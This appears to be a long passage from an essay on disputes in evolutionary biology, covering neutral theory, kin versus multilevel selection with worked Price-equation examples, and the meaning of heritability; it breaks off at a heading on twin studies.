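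The dispute mattered outside biology, for example in judging how much harm fallout from nuclear tests would do to later generations. According to Beatty's *Weighing the risks* (1987), Muller and Dobzhansky each warned that accepting the other's view too soon could lead to misguided social policy. Each therefore demanded a high standard of evidence, which helped keep the dispute at a stalemate.

In 1966 Harry Harris, and independently Richard Lewontin and Jack Hubby, published a more direct way to look for variation. They used an electric field to pull proteins through a gel, so that different versions of a protein could end up in different places. They found far more variation than the classical position allowed. In Lewontin and Hubby's fruit flies, an average individual had two different versions of about 12% of the genes examined, well short of Wallace's figure of half.

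Beatty regards these results as striking support for the balance position, but says they redirected the controversy more than they ended it. Biologists now knew roughly how much variation there was, but not why it existed. Those who doubted that selection preserved the variation could accept the measurements and look for another explanation. Beatty calls the new dispute "neoclassical"/balance, and notes that worries about social policy no longer kept the controversy going.

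### Kimura's neutral theory

The other explanation was that much of the variation makes no difference to survival or reproduction. Motoo Kimura proposed this in 1968, and Jack King and Thomas Jukes argued for it in 1969 in "Non-Darwinian Evolution". The journal at first rejected their paper, which one reviewer thought obviously false and another obviously true.

Dietrich (2006) shows in *Three Perspectives on Neutrality and Drift in Molecular Evolution* how much Kimura's view changed. In a 1964 paper with James Crow, Kimura used neutral mutations as a mathematical simplification and called that model unrealistic. Four years later, he argued that most molecular changes that spread through a species are neutral. They spread by *random drift*, meaning chance differences in which copies of a gene parents pass on.

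Kimura's opponents, the selectionists, thought natural selection had spread most of these changes because they were useful. De Jong, van Oosterhout and colleagues point out in *Moderating the neutralist–selectionist debate* that both sides soon agreed that many mutations are harmful and that selection removes them. Kimura also accepted that selection spreads some beneficial ones. The two sides disagreed about what share of the changes that spread were beneficial.

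A formula used by both sides shows what is at stake. In a population of *N* individuals, there are 2*N* copies of each gene, and a new mutation starts as one of them. Suppose each copy of the mutation raises its carrier's reproductive success by a fraction *s*. In an idealised population, the chance that the mutation eventually replaces every other version, which biologists call *fixation*, is

(1 − e^(−2*s*))/(1 − e^(−4*Ns*)).

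A neutral mutation's chance of fixation is 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the population size, because each of the 2*N* copies of the gene has the same chance. If *N* is 10,000, that is 1 in 20,000, or 0.00005. A mutation with a selective advantage *s* of 0.000001 has a chance of about 0.000051, which is 2% higher, so in practice it behaves like a neutral one. A mutation with *s* = 0.001 has a chance of about 0.002, which is 40 times that of a neutral one, but it still disappears about 998 times out of 1,000.

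The formula does not settle the dispute, because the outcome also depends on how many mutations of each type arise. If 40 neutral mutations arise for each beneficial one with *s* = 0.001, half of the changes that reach fixation will be neutral. If 400 arise, ten out of eleven will be. Nobody could count how many new mutations of each type arose in nature, so people could agree on the mathematics and still disagree about what share of the changes was neutral.

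In 1973 Tomoko Ohta extended the theory to mutations that are slightly harmful. If *s* is −0.00001, a mutation in a population of 10,000 reaches fixation about 81% as often as a neutral one. In a population of a million, it practically never does. Ohta's *nearly neutral* theory therefore predicts that small populations will accumulate slightly harmful changes that large ones eliminate. Kimura remarked that if his theory was "non-Darwinism", hers was "anti-Darwinian".

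### Fifteen years of indecisive tests

Kimura's first argument was that proteins had evolved too fast for selection to have driven most of the changes. Kern and Hahn observe in *The Neutral Theory in Light of Natural Selection* that he overestimated the number of protein-coding sites in the genome by a factor of more than a hundred, and that correcting this alone removes the problem.

By 1971 Kimura and Ohta relied more on the *molecular clock*. In 1965 Emile Zuckerkandl and Linus Pauling had reported that the number of differences between two species' versions of a protein is roughly proportional to the time since the species separated. Neutral theory explains this. If each copy of a gene mutates at a rate *u* per generation, 2*Nu* new mutations arise each generation in a population of size *N*, and a fraction 1/(2*N*) of them reach fixation. The population size cancels, so changes accumulate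 at the mutation rate *u*. For clearly beneficial mutations with selective advantage *s*, the chance of fixation is about 2*s*, which gives a rate of 4*Nsu*. That rate should vary, because *N* and *s* vary.

But the clock was not very regular. Ohta and Kimura themselves found in 1971 that the rates for two proteins varied more than expected by chance. They put this down to a few beneficial mutations, while critics took such irregularities as evidence against the theory. In 1983 Kimura complained that these critics could not see the forest for the trees.

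Other tests failed in a similar way. In 1974 Francisco Ayala's group measured protein variation in fruit flies. Their neutral model predicted that most genes would have close to the average level of variation, but the levels were spread fairly evenly, with an excess of genes that hardly varied. King replied that the model's assumptions other than neutrality could be wrong, and other biologists noted that the gel method lumped different versions of a gene together. Both sides revised their models. In Dietrich's account, biologists did not consider most of the tests from 1970 to 1985 decisive.

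This period comes close to an example of exhaustion, but it ended when biologists obtained large numbers of DNA sequences. In 1991 John McDonald and Martin Kreitman published a test that compares mutations that change a protein with "silent" ones that do not. If the protein-changing mutations that survive in a species are neutral, the ratio of the two types should be the same within a species as between species. Suppose biologists find 10 protein-changing and 50 silent differences within a species, and 40 protein-changing and 100 silent differences between it and a related species. The ratio within the species is 1 to 5, so they would expect 20 protein-changing differences between the two species. They would estimate that selection spread the other 20, half of the total.

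The estimated share of amino acid changes driven by positive selection is about half in fruit flies and about zero overall in humans, though Kern and Hahn point to strong signs of selection in human proteins that interact with pathogens. Galtier (2024), in *Half a Century of Controversy*, reports estimates across species from nearly zero to roughly 90%, and attributes part of this range to differences in the genes and methods used.

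Galtier concludes that, for proteins, the evidence refutes Kimura's claim that most observable changes are neutral, but also proves that drift is important in their evolution. As Ohta predicted, species with small populations have accumulated relatively more protein-changing mutations. For DNA as a whole, much of which has no known function, de Jong and colleagues say that biologists generally accept the neutral hypothesis for many species.

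### Whether such disputes depolarise

In 2006 Dietrich judged that the controversy over neutral molecular evolution had "significantly depolarized". He wrote that all molecular evolutionists accepted neutral changes and drift, even if they still quibbled about how much neutrality there was. Deaven reports that in 2020 Dietrich said scientists in such disputes generally start from highly polarised positions and move closer together over time.

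The speciation dispute fits this pattern well. The classical/balance dispute fits less well, because the new measurements led to a different disagreement before biologists had reached a compromise. The neutralist dispute is a harder test, because it flared up again in 2018, when Kern and Hahn wrote in an article for the neutral theory's fiftieth anniversary that the theory had been "overwhelmingly rejected".

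Kern and Hahn inferred that selection influences almost every part of the genome. Their main evidence was that, in nearly every species examined, the parts of the genome with little recombination also have little variation. Selection can explain this because when a beneficial mutation spreads or a harmful one disappears, the DNA next to it on the chromosome spreads or disappears too. The less recombination there is, the longer the stretch of DNA affected.

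Neutralists can accept this evidence because they have always agreed that selection removes harmful mutations, which produces the same pattern. De Jong and colleagues list the pattern among the invalid arguments against the neutral hypothesis. Kern and Hahn admit that it is unclear whether beneficial or harmful mutations are mainly responsible. But they argue that Kimura and Ohta explained variation within a species as a balance between mutation and drift, and the pattern counts against that explanation.

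Jeffrey Jensen and colleagues defended the theory in a 2019 rebuttal. Some of this renewed argument is over what "neutral theory" means, since de Jong and colleagues distinguish three versions of the neutral hypothesis: Kimura's original, the revision that allows for many harmful mutations, and Ohta's. If the parties gave up the phrase, as Chalmers's test requires, they would still disagree about what share of protein changes selection has spread in each species. Galtier thinks most researchers now ask that question.

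In 2025 Jianzhi Zhang's group at the University of Michigan suggested why the two sides might find it so hard to agree. Based on experiments on single-celled organisms such as yeast, the group reported that beneficial mutations are much more common than neutral theory allows. But if the environment often changes before such a mutation spreads, the mutation may become harmful and disappear. The changes that reach fixation could then look neutral even though selection is acting all the time. If that is right, the share of neutral changes is a poor guide to how much selection occurs.

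The participants' positions have moved closer together. Even Kern and Hahn, the harshest recent critics of the neutral theory, accept that neutral mutations are common, which was not the orthodox view in 1968. The subject still arouses strong feelings, though, and Galtier suggests several reasons. Biologists who study large vertebrates work on small populations, where drift is stronger than in the large populations of flies or microbes that others study. Some researchers want to know how organisms adapt and find neutral explanations pointless, while others study genomes for their own sake and think that ignoring drift is close to malpractice.

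### Whether the disputes were worth having

Beatty doubted the value of knowing how often a cause operates. By Deaven's account, he imagined biologists who believe that one cause explains 55% of cases and another 45%, and then discover that the figures are reversed. He thought they would have learned little, because the figures are an accident of history and evolution may change them again. He suspected that biologists pursue these disputes largely for social and financial reasons.

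*Fighting about frequency* (Kovaka 2021) replies that a dispute can be worthwhile even if it is never resolved and its central question is uninteresting. Biologists who want to show that a cause is common have to find out what conditions it needs. For example, researchers trying to prove that Mayr had underrated sympatric speciation learned how selection, mating and recombination interact, and that knowledge is useful however common sympatric speciation turns out to be.

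The neutralist dispute also led biologists to a cause that neither side had considered. The proportion of the DNA letters G and C varies widely along the human genome. In the 1980s, some biologists explained the G- and C-rich regions of mammals and birds as an adaptation to warm blood. According to Galtier, the cause is a bias in recombination. An individual that inherits a G or C from one parent and an A or T from the other passes on the G or C slightly more than half the time, so G and C can spread without benefiting the organism. Galtier thinks this discovery may be one of the controversy's greatest successes.

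Kovaka and Novick argue that biologists can lose knowledge about particular cases as they learn more about what causes can do. They separate a cause's *competence*, its ability to produce an effect, from its *responsibility* for a particular case. Suppose that in 1981 biologists correctly attributed a pair of species to a geographic barrier, because recombination seemed to rule out speciation without one (sympatric speciation). A few years later they learn that sympatric speciation is possible if the relevant genes lie close together. They now know more about speciation in general, but can no longer justify their explanation of this pair. Kovaka and Novick hold that such a loss is often temporary.

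When one of their reviewers objected that the earlier explanation had only seemed justified, they replied that scientists can be justified in ignoring an alternative if the best evidence at the time counts against it. This reply is reasonable if someone had made a careful case against the alternative, but less convincing if scientists had dismissed it out of habit. In either case, biologists in 2000 had good reason to be less confident than their predecessors in 1963 about the origins of many particular species.

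Deaven defends the percentages, arguing that evolutionary biologists mostly explain the past, so it does not matter much if the figures change in future. If biologists knew that selection had produced 90% of traits of some type, they would have a sensible starting guess about the next one they found. Deaven concedes that this helps less when the split is closer to even. A more serious difficulty is that biologists need a reliable figure for the right group of cases. An average over species would be a poor guide to any one species if the true values range as widely as Galtier's estimates.

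Deaven also thinks that Beatty and Kovaka separate a cause's frequency too sharply from its strength, since many disputes involve both. Suppose 80% of young male prairie dogs leave home when they have many close relatives nearby and food is scarce. If 30% leave when food is scarce but they have few relatives nearby, and 60% leave when they have many relatives nearby but food is plentiful, then relatives have the stronger effect, a difference of 50 percentage points compared with 20 for food. Both causes act on the same animals, so it would be a mistake to count how many animals each explains.

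Ohta's theory brought the same issue into the neutralist dispute. Selection and drift both act on a slightly harmful mutation, and the formula for fixation shows how their relative strength depends on *N* and *s*. Deaven argues that biologists came to ask about strength because the observed frequencies did not fit their expectations. Deaven's other example is the argument over group selection, in which theorists predicted that a weak cause would rarely matter and experimenters disagreed. Two examples don't show that this happens often, and Deaven admits that if it doesn't, some of Beatty's scepticism may be warranted.

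Kern and Hahn give a more practical reason to care about frequency. Geneticists often reconstruct a species' past population sizes and migrations from its DNA, using methods that assume the variation is neutral. If selection has affected much of that variation, they may infer migrations that never happened, or changes in the size of a population that was stable. They therefore need at least a rough idea of how common neutral variation is. It is harder to think of a calculation that depends on the percentage of species that arose without a geographical barrier, so Beatty's scepticism is more convincing there.

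## Kin selection and group selection: two ways to divide the same change

Biologists first argued about how often group selection happens, as they did with speciation without a barrier. In *group selection*, a trait spreads because groups that have more of it do better than other groups. From the 1970s, biologists also asked whether group selection is a separate cause or just another description of *kin selection*, in which animals spread their genes by helping relatives. The two theories can take mathematical forms that always give the same total for evolutionary change. This equivalence ended the dispute for some biologists. Others replied that two calculations can give the same total even if only one describes what caused the change.

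Both theories are mainly attempts to explain altruism. In biology, altruism means behaviour that lowers an animal's own *fitness* (roughly the number of offspring it leaves) and raises another's. Worker ants that raise the queen's young instead of their own are an extreme example. Natural selection should remove such behaviour, because animals that accept help without giving any leave more offspring.

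### From the good of the group to the help of relatives

In 1962 the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued that animals often hold back from breeding so that their group does not run out of food. He reasoned that groups whose members showed this restraint would outlast other groups. *Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026) reports that biologists at the time quite often explained behaviour by the good of the group or the species.

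George Williams replied in 1966 that biologists should not appeal to the group when selection on individuals explains the same facts more simply. A bird that lays fewer eggs than it could, for example, may raise more chicks because it can feed them all. John Maynard Smith had already modelled mice living in separate haystacks, and his results suggested that altruists would survive only under narrow conditions, such as small groups with little migration between them. Otherwise selfish animals would enter altruistic groups and take over. Most biologists came to regard group selection as possible but weak.

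By then they had an alternative. J. B. S. Haldane is supposed to have joked that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins, because a brother shares half of one's genes and a cousin an eighth. In 1964 W. D. Hamilton turned this idea into a theory, which Maynard Smith named kin selection. *Hamilton's rule* states that natural selection favours a social behaviour if

*rb* > *c*,

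where *c* is the cost to the animal that performs the behaviour, *b* is the benefit to the recipient, and *r* is the relatedness between them. If helping costs 1 offspring and gives the recipient 4 more, it spreads when relatedness is above 1/4.

Kin selection theory predicts that organisms will direct costly help mainly towards relatives. *Kin Selection and Its Critics* (Birch and Okasha, 2015) reports ample confirmation of this in microbes, insects and vertebrates. Frank (2013) describes how biologists refined the theory's account of causes by working on problems such as why animals leave home and why some species produce more daughters than sons.

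Group selection came back in a more careful form. In 1975 David Sloan Wilson modelled temporary groups whose members affect one another's fitness and then mix back into the wider population. Altruists do worse than their selfish companions in every mixed group, but groups with more altruists produce more offspring, and the regular mixing keeps selfish animals from taking over everywhere. Biologists call this approach *multilevel selection*, because selection acts both within and between groups. Also in 1975, Hamilton restated his own theory in terms of selection within and between groups, using an equation George Price had published in 1970.

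### One population, divided two ways

*Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* (Kramer and Meunier, 2016) gives an example in which animals interact in pairs. Two selfish animals, which never help, leave 3 offspring each. An altruist always helps, which reduces its own offspring by 1 and increases its partner's by 4. Two altruists therefore leave 6 offspring each. In a mixed pair, the altruist leaves 2 and the selfish animal leaves 7.

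Suppose half the animals are altruists, and 3/8 of the pairs consist of two altruists, 3/8 of two selfish animals and 1/4 of one of each. Three-quarters of the altruists then have an altruist as a partner, compared with a quarter of the selfish animals. The difference, 1/2, is the relatedness *r*. Hamilton originally defined relatedness by shared ancestry, but biologists now count genetic similarity between partners, whatever produced it.

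An altruist leaves 5 offspring on average (three-quarters of 6 plus a quarter of 2), and a selfish animal leaves 4. If offspring take after their parents, altruists make up 5/9 of the next generation, or about 56%.

Price's equation gives the same answer in a form that biologists can divide up. Let *p* be 1 for an altruist and 0 for a selfish animal, let *w* be the animal's number of offspring, and let a bar mean the average over the population. The altruists' share of the next generation is the average of *w* times *p*, divided by *w̄*. Subtracting their present share, *p̄*, and multiplying by *w̄* gives

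*w̄* Δ*p̄* = (average of *wp*) − *w̄p̄* = cov(*w*, *p*).

The right-hand side is the *covariance* of fitness and the trait, a measure of how much they rise and fall together. Here it is 2.5 − 4.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Dividing by the average fitness of 4.5 gives a change of about 0.056, the rise from 50% to 56%. The full equation has another term for offspring that differ systematically from their parents, for example because of mutation.

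To divide the covariance by kin selection, biologists express each animal's fitness in terms of its own trait, *p*, and its partner's, *p*′. In the example, *w* = 3 − *cp* + *bp*′, with *c* = 1 and *b* = 4. Relatedness is the covariance of *p*′ and *p* divided by the variance of *p*, which measures how much the trait varies and is 0.25 in this population. It follows that

cov(*w*, *p*) = var(*p*) × (*rb* − *c*) = 0.25 × (0.5 × 4 − 1) = 0.25.

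The covariance is positive exactly when *rb* is greater than *c*, which is Hamilton's rule. The cost of helping contributes −0.25 and the partner's help contributes 0.5.

To divide the covariance by multilevel selection, let *P* and *W* be the average trait and the average fitness in each pair. Then

cov(*w*, *p*) = cov(*W*, *P*) + average of cov(*w*, *p*) within pairs.

Pairs of altruists average 6 offspring per animal, mixed pairs 4.5 and selfish pairs 3, so the covariance between altruism and offspring number across pairs is 0.5625. Within a mixed pair, the altruist has fewer offspring than its partner, and the covariance is −1.25. Within the other pairs it is zero, because both members are the same. A quarter of the pairs are mixed, so the average covariance within pairs is −0.3125. Adding this to the covariance across pairs again gives 0.25.

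The two methods still agree if the pairing changes. If animals pair at random, relatedness is 0 and altruism declines. The kin calculation gives 0.25 × (0 − 1) and the multilevel one gives 0.375 − 0.625, and both equal −0.25. At a relatedness of 1/4, both methods give zero.

### Why many thought the dispute was over

Measuring how fast altruism spreads cannot favour either theory if both always give the same total. Kramer and Meunier write that Hamilton's result closed the debate "in some minds", because the choice then seemed a matter of taste. In 2015, Birch and Okasha thought that most social evolution specialists accepted the equivalence.

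Some of those specialists still thought kin selection was the better tool. Stuart West and two colleagues argued in 2008 that its models were easier to use and test, and that talk of group selection caused confusion and wasted effort. Kin selection also works for animals whose neighbourhoods overlap, whereas the multilevel calculation requires every animal to belong to exactly one group. It also lets biologists treat an animal as if it were trying to maximise its *inclusive fitness*, which counts the animal's effects on its own and others' reproduction, weighted by relatedness. Birch and Okasha warn that the best proof of this idea assumes that costs and benefits simply add together, and often they do not.

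The equivalence did not vindicate Wynne-Edwards. His opponents objected mainly that he had assumed selection between groups would usually outweigh selection within them. Both calculations show that it often will not, and biologists nearly settled that question.

The equivalence also holds for only one kind of group selection. In the example, pairs matter because they affect how many offspring each animal leaves. Some groups, such as colonies that split in two, also produce new groups, and biologists may want to know which kinds of group become more common. Simon and colleagues, whose work Kramer and Meunier describe, argue that the two theories are usually not equivalent when groups split or die out at different times, because Price's equation describes change over only one step.

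### The 2010 attack and the versions of Hamilton's rule

In August 2010 Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson published a strongly worded attack on kin selection theory in *Nature*. Wilson, an authority on ants, had once supported the theory enthusiastically. By 2005 he and Bert Hölldobler had concluded that ecological conditions mattered more than close relatedness in the origin of insect colonies with sterile workers. The 2010 paper went further and stated that Hamilton's rule "almost never holds".

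In March 2011 *Nature* published a reply with 137 signatories, who accused Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson of misunderstanding evolutionary theory and misrepresenting the evidence. Another group of defenders wrote that it was "simply incorrect" to say that Hamilton's rule almost never holds. Birch and Okasha show that both sides can be right about the rule, because each meant something different by "cost" and "benefit".

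Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson used "cost" and "benefit" to mean the payoffs in a particular model, and in that sense the rule is exact only if payoffs are additive. Suppose that in the example two altruists get in each other's way, so that each leaves 4.5 offspring instead of 6. The cost of helping a selfish partner is still 1 and the benefit is still 4, so at a relatedness of 1/2 the rule predicts that altruism will spread. But in a population that is half altruists, an altruist leaves 3.875 offspring on average and a selfish animal leaves 4, so altruism declines.

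Their critics used "cost" and "benefit" to mean the average effects of helping in the current population, which biologists calculate by fitting a straight-line formula to everyone's fitness. Here the average cost is 1.75 and the average benefit is 3.25. Half of 3.25 is less than 1.75, so the rule correctly gives a decline. Under these definitions, the rule holds however complicated the payoffs are, because the costs and benefits come from the same fitnesses that determine the outcome.

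The disadvantage is that these averages change as the population changes. While altruists are very rare, the cost in the example is about 1.5 and the benefit about 3.5, so altruism spreads. If relatedness stays at 1/2, altruism stops spreading when altruists make up a third of the population. The rule is correct at every stage, but someone who measured the cost and benefit early and assumed they were fixed would wrongly predict that altruism would take over.

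Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson concluded that the general version of Hamilton's rule explains nothing. Birch and Okasha disagree, arguing that a principle can explain by showing what different models have in common, even if it predicts badly. They add that neither side was discussing the version most researchers use, which is an approximation that assumes weak selection.

Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues have argued that kin and multilevel selection are not equivalent. In Birch and Okasha's view, this claim comes from comparing the restricted version of Hamilton's rule with the general version of multilevel selection.

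Chalmers's test for verbal disputes would remove the apparent contradiction over Hamilton's rule but leave two disagreements. One is about what a formula must do to count as an explanation. The other is about whether ecology or relatedness did more to produce ant colonies. This second disagreement concerns the strength of causes rather than their frequency, and biologists need evidence about the history of the colonies to resolve it.

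### Whether the parts of the sum are causes

At a symposium dinner in Paris in 2010, an economist asked some biologists why any mention of group selection led to a ferocious argument. Three hours later, they were arguing ferociously about it themselves. The philosopher Samir Okasha tells this story in *Kin selection, group selection and altruism*, published by Oxford University Press. He thinks it is unclear whether the two sides disagree about anything empirical, but he rejects the view that they are arguing only about words. In his view, the argument persists partly because biologists want to know what causes evolutionary change, while their equations describe only statistical associations.

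Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, illustrate the problem with a case that goes back to Williams. If fast deer escape predators more often than slow ones, a herd of fast deer will do better than a herd of slow deer. The covariance between herds is then positive, even though each deer survives because of its own speed, not because of its herd.

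The multilevel formula can give misleading numbers, as a variation on the earlier example shows. Suppose that half the animals are fast, in the same mixture of pairs, and that a fast animal leaves 4 offspring and a slow one 3, whatever its partner is like. The covariance is again 0.25, and the formula assigns 0.1875 of it, or three-quarters, to differences between pairs, even though each animal would leave the same number of offspring if it lived alone.

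Okasha and Otsuka represent the difference with causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. For the deer, a single arrow runs from an animal's own trait to its fitness. For altruism, a second arrow runs from the group's average trait to the animal's fitness. Price's equation can give the same covariance between groups in both cases, so a biologist needs other evidence to tell which graph is correct. Okasha and Otsuka deny that the equation separates the levels cleanly, whereas Hamilton had written that it provides a "formal separation of levels of selection".

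In some cases, one of the two theories seems to describe the causes better. Some genes get into more than their fair share of an organism's sperm or eggs and harm the organism. Birch and Okasha find it natural to describe these cases as group selection, with selection favoring the gene within the organism and acting against it between organisms. They prefer kin selection for animals that meet in pairs and then separate, because such pairs are "groups in name only". That applies to the altruists in the example if they meet only briefly. They admit that these are intuitions about simple cases, not a general theory.

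Kramer and Meunier think such considerations may explain where each theory has succeeded. Biologists readily accepted multilevel selection for the evolution of many-celled organisms from single cells, where the group eventually becomes an individual. They have been slower to accept it for animal behaviour, because many of the animal groups they study are short-lived sets of relatives. Insect colonies fall between these cases, and biologists have argued about them most fiercely.

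### Two measures of group selection that disagree

Supporters of multilevel selection also disagree among themselves about how to measure it. One alternative to Price's formula is *contextual analysis*, which counts group selection only if the group's average trait still affects an animal's fitness after allowing for the animal's own trait. For the fast and slow animals, it sensibly finds no group effect, because a partner's speed doesn't affect an animal's fitness.

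For the altruists, contextual analysis expresses fitness as *w* = 3 − 5*p* + 8*P*. The 5 is larger than the cost of helping because it is the difference in offspring between the two animals in a mixed pair, which leave 2 and 7. Multiplying each coefficient by the variance of its trait gives −1.25 for the individual and 1.5 for the group. The total is still 0.25, but the parts are much larger than those from Price's formula.

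Contextual analysis also gives an odd result when groups share a fixed amount of food. Suppose every pair leaves 6 offspring in total, and a greedy animal has 4 of them if its partner is not greedy. Most researchers see no group selection here, because all pairs do equally well. Price's formula likewise gives a group effect of zero, but contextual analysis gives a negative one, because an animal has fewer offspring when its partner is greedy.

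| Trait | Total | Price's formula: between pairs | Price's formula: within pairs | Contextual analysis: group | Contextual analysis: individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping | 0.25 | 0.5625 | −0.3125 | 1.5 | −1.25 |
| Speed | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Greed | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 | −0.375 | 0.5 |

One of Okasha's problem cases shows why no statistical method could be right every time. Suppose the individuals are genes rather than animals, and each pair is the two copies of a gene in one organism. An organism with two copies of version A produces 4 sperm or eggs, and one with two copies of version B produces 2. An organism with one of each produces 3, of which 2 carry A because A distorts the usual equal split. Every A copy therefore leaves 2 descendants and every B copy leaves 1, whatever its partner.

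This is the same pattern as for fast and slow animals, where one type always leaves one more offspring than the other. Contextual analysis again gives a group effect of zero, but here that seems wrong, because organisms with more copies of A are more fertile. Price's formula correctly gives selection at both levels. The two cases differ in how the numbers came about, which can't be determined from the numbers alone.

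In *Identifying Causes of Social Evolution*, Thies and Watson (2021) conclude that the two methods assume different causal graphs, and that only an experiment can show which is right. They discuss water striders, insects that live on the surface of water. Aggressive males mate more often, but females leave patches where the males are too aggressive, so every male there loses chances to mate.

A biologist could stop the females from leaving and see whether a male's success still depends on how aggressive the other males on his patch are. If it does, the males are competing for the females, and Price's formula fits better. If each male's success depends only on his own aggressiveness, contextual analysis fits better. Thies and Watson do not claim that such an experiment is always feasible, and they acknowledge that in some species neither method will fit.

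This weakens the claim that no empirical questions remain, since we can't learn from formal equivalence how female water striders affect male competition. Thies and Watson also argue that multilevel selection improves on kin selection because it yields testable claims about how groups affect their members. That is a good reason to study those effects but a weaker reason to prefer one theory's vocabulary, because a supporter of kin selection could add the same causes to a kin model.

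### Lloyd's four questions

The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd has argued that "What is the unit of selection?" combines four questions that may have different answers. As Martins and Nomura explain them, biologists may be asking which entities interact with their surroundings in ways that make some more successful than others, or which entities pass on their structure to the next generation. Biologists may also be asking which entities benefit from evolution in the long run, or which have adaptations, in the sense of features that look designed for a purpose.

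In the altruist example, pairs can count as units that succeed or fail, because pairs with more altruists leave more offspring. Genes are what pass from one generation to the next. But if the pairs separate after one meeting, it would be strange to say that a pair has adaptations. So one biologist can say that group selection is at work and another can deny it, and both may be right if they have different questions in mind.

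Supporters of kin selection and multilevel selection also disagree about when a group can have adaptations. In some insect colonies, workers stop one another from laying eggs, which biologists call policing. According to Kramer and Meunier, supporters of kin selection say that a group can have adaptations only if mechanisms such as policing have already removed conflict among its members. Supporters of multilevel selection often count policing itself as an adaptation of the group. The two sides can agree on everything the workers do and how the behaviour evolved, so this part of the dispute seems to be about the meaning of "group adaptation".

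Lloyd's distinctions split the original question, but part of it remains. Biologists still have to find out, species by species, whether a group's make-up affects its members' success and whether conflict within the group has ended.

### How researchers treat the equivalence

In October 2026, Martins and Nomura published the most systematic evidence on how researchers view the equivalence. They searched two databases in July 2025 and selected 94 studies that develop, compare or assess models of group or multilevel selection. Of these, 68 discuss equivalence in some depth.

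Of the 68 studies, 12 accept the equivalence of kin selection and group selection without qualification, and three reject it. Another 14 accept that the mathematics is equivalent but hold that the explanations differ. The remaining 39 say that equivalence depends on the case or on how the theories are set out.

The proportions among biologists may be quite different from these counts of studies, since people who think Hamilton settled the matter in 1975 have little reason to write about it. Martins made all the coding decisions, and nobody else coded the studies independently. The search covered only titles and keywords and required a word beginning with "model". It may have missed many books, which have been important in this debate, and work on kin selection that does not discuss group selection.

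The review also casts some doubt on a popular explanation of why the argument continues. Kramer and Meunier suggest that supporters of kin selection usually look for the behaviour evolution will settle on, while supporters of multilevel selection measure change as it happens. On this view the theories complement each other. Martins and Nomura found 27 studies concerned mainly with adaptation and 33 mainly with change, but the other 34 covered both or fitted neither description. Studies in the two main groups were about equally likely to divide up evolutionary change to explain its causes (56% and 61%).

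Among the studies that discuss equivalence, 7 of the 19 concerned with adaptation accept it without qualification, compared with 3 of the 23 concerned with change. These numbers are too small to show that the difference is real.

### What students learn about the dispute

*Multilevel Selection in the Margins* (Greene, McPeek and colleagues, 2025) examined nine undergraduate textbooks widely used in the United States, five on evolution and four on animal behaviour. All nine mention group selection, but only three use the term "multilevel selection". Six define natural selection as acting on individuals, which rules out group selection before students reach the chapter on it. The books contain 76 examples of kin selection and 42 of multilevel selection, and more than two-fifths of the multilevel examples are invented.

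Greene and colleagues also found 33 passages about the controversy. The textbook authors rejected multilevel selection in about two-thirds of them and fully supported it in 9%. In 30%, they said that it works in theory, but added either that there is little evidence for it or that it is mathematically equivalent to selection on individuals or kin. (Some passages fell into more than one category.) Of the passages in which they argued that individual selection gives a better explanation, 62% included no reason.

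The researchers want textbooks to give multilevel selection more room, and they acknowledge that many of their own projects are on it. A textbook author who accepts the equivalence could reasonably teach only kin selection, since it gives the same totals and is often easier to use. But the equivalence is no reason to call multilevel selection false, because any evidence about the total change supports both theories equally. Textbooks that reject multilevel selection treat the verdict on Wynne-Edwards as if it also applied to this later theory.

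## Nature versus nurture and the meaning of heritability

Geneticists who study human differences ask how much of the variation among people comes from genes and how much from environments. This question replaced an older, broader one, whether inheritance or upbringing does more to make people what they are. For many traits, geneticists can give a rough answer to the newer question. But many people still want an answer to the older one, or want to know what schools and governments can change, and they can't learn either from a figure for the variation.

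### From Galton's scales to Fisher's variance

The English scientist Francis Galton treated nature and nurture as competing influences. In *History of Twins* (1875), he wanted to find how much each contributed to people's character and ability. He wrote to twins and their relatives to ask whether twins who were alike as children had later become less alike, and whether unlike twins had become more alike by sharing a home, teachers and friends. About eighty replies described twins who were closely alike, and 35 of these gave details.

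Galton found little sign that upbringing had changed either kind of pair. Karl Pearson's *Life and Letters of Francis Galton* quotes his conclusion that "nature prevails enormously over nurture". Galton added the condition that the differences in nurture be no greater than those usual among people of the same rank in the same country. This condition matters because it implies that the answer depends on how much people's environments differ.

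Galton did not compare identical with fraternal twins, as the best-known later twin studies did. Burbridge (2001) notes in *Francis Galton on twins, heredity and social class* that the modern concept of identical twins did not yet exist.

In 1918 the statistician Ronald Fisher changed what researchers were dividing. He showed that many genes of small effect, each inherited as Mendel had described, could produce traits that vary smoothly, such as height. To do this he worked with the *variance*, the average squared distance of individuals from the mean. If two causes act independently and their effects simply add up, the variances they produce add up too. Fisher could therefore write

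*V*<sub>P</sub> = *V*<sub>G</sub> + *V*<sub>E</sub>,

where *V*<sub>P</sub> is the variance of the trait, *V*<sub>G</sub> is the part that comes from genetic differences and *V*<sub>E</sub> is the part that comes from environmental differences.

*Hazards inherent in interdisciplinary behavioral research* credits the animal breeder Jay Lush with introducing *heritability*, the genetic share of the variance, or *V*<sub>G</sub>/*V*<sub>P</sub>. Geneticists call this ratio broad heritability. Narrow heritability counts only the additive part of the genetic variance, which leaves out effects that depend on particular combinations of genes. Breeders need the narrow version because it predicts how animals respond to selection. If they breed only from bulls and cows that are each 10 kilograms heavier than the average for their sex, and the narrow heritability of weight is 0.3, they can expect the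 calves to grow up about 3 kilograms heavier than average.

*Interpreting Heritability Causally* (Lynch and Bourrat, 2017) says that "nature" in this framework came to mean genetic differences, and "nurture" environmental differences. This differs greatly from Galton's question. Genes are essential for growing legs, but nearly all the variation in how many legs people have comes from accidents and surgery, so the heritability of leg number is close to zero.

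Heritability can also change while the genes and their effects stay the same. Suppose the genetic and environmental variances of a trait are both 10, so its heritability is 10/20, or 0.50. If everybody's diet and schooling become more alike, and the environmental variance falls to 5, the heritability rises to 10/15, or 0.67. A high figure may therefore be a sign that a society treats its members equally.

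### What twins can show

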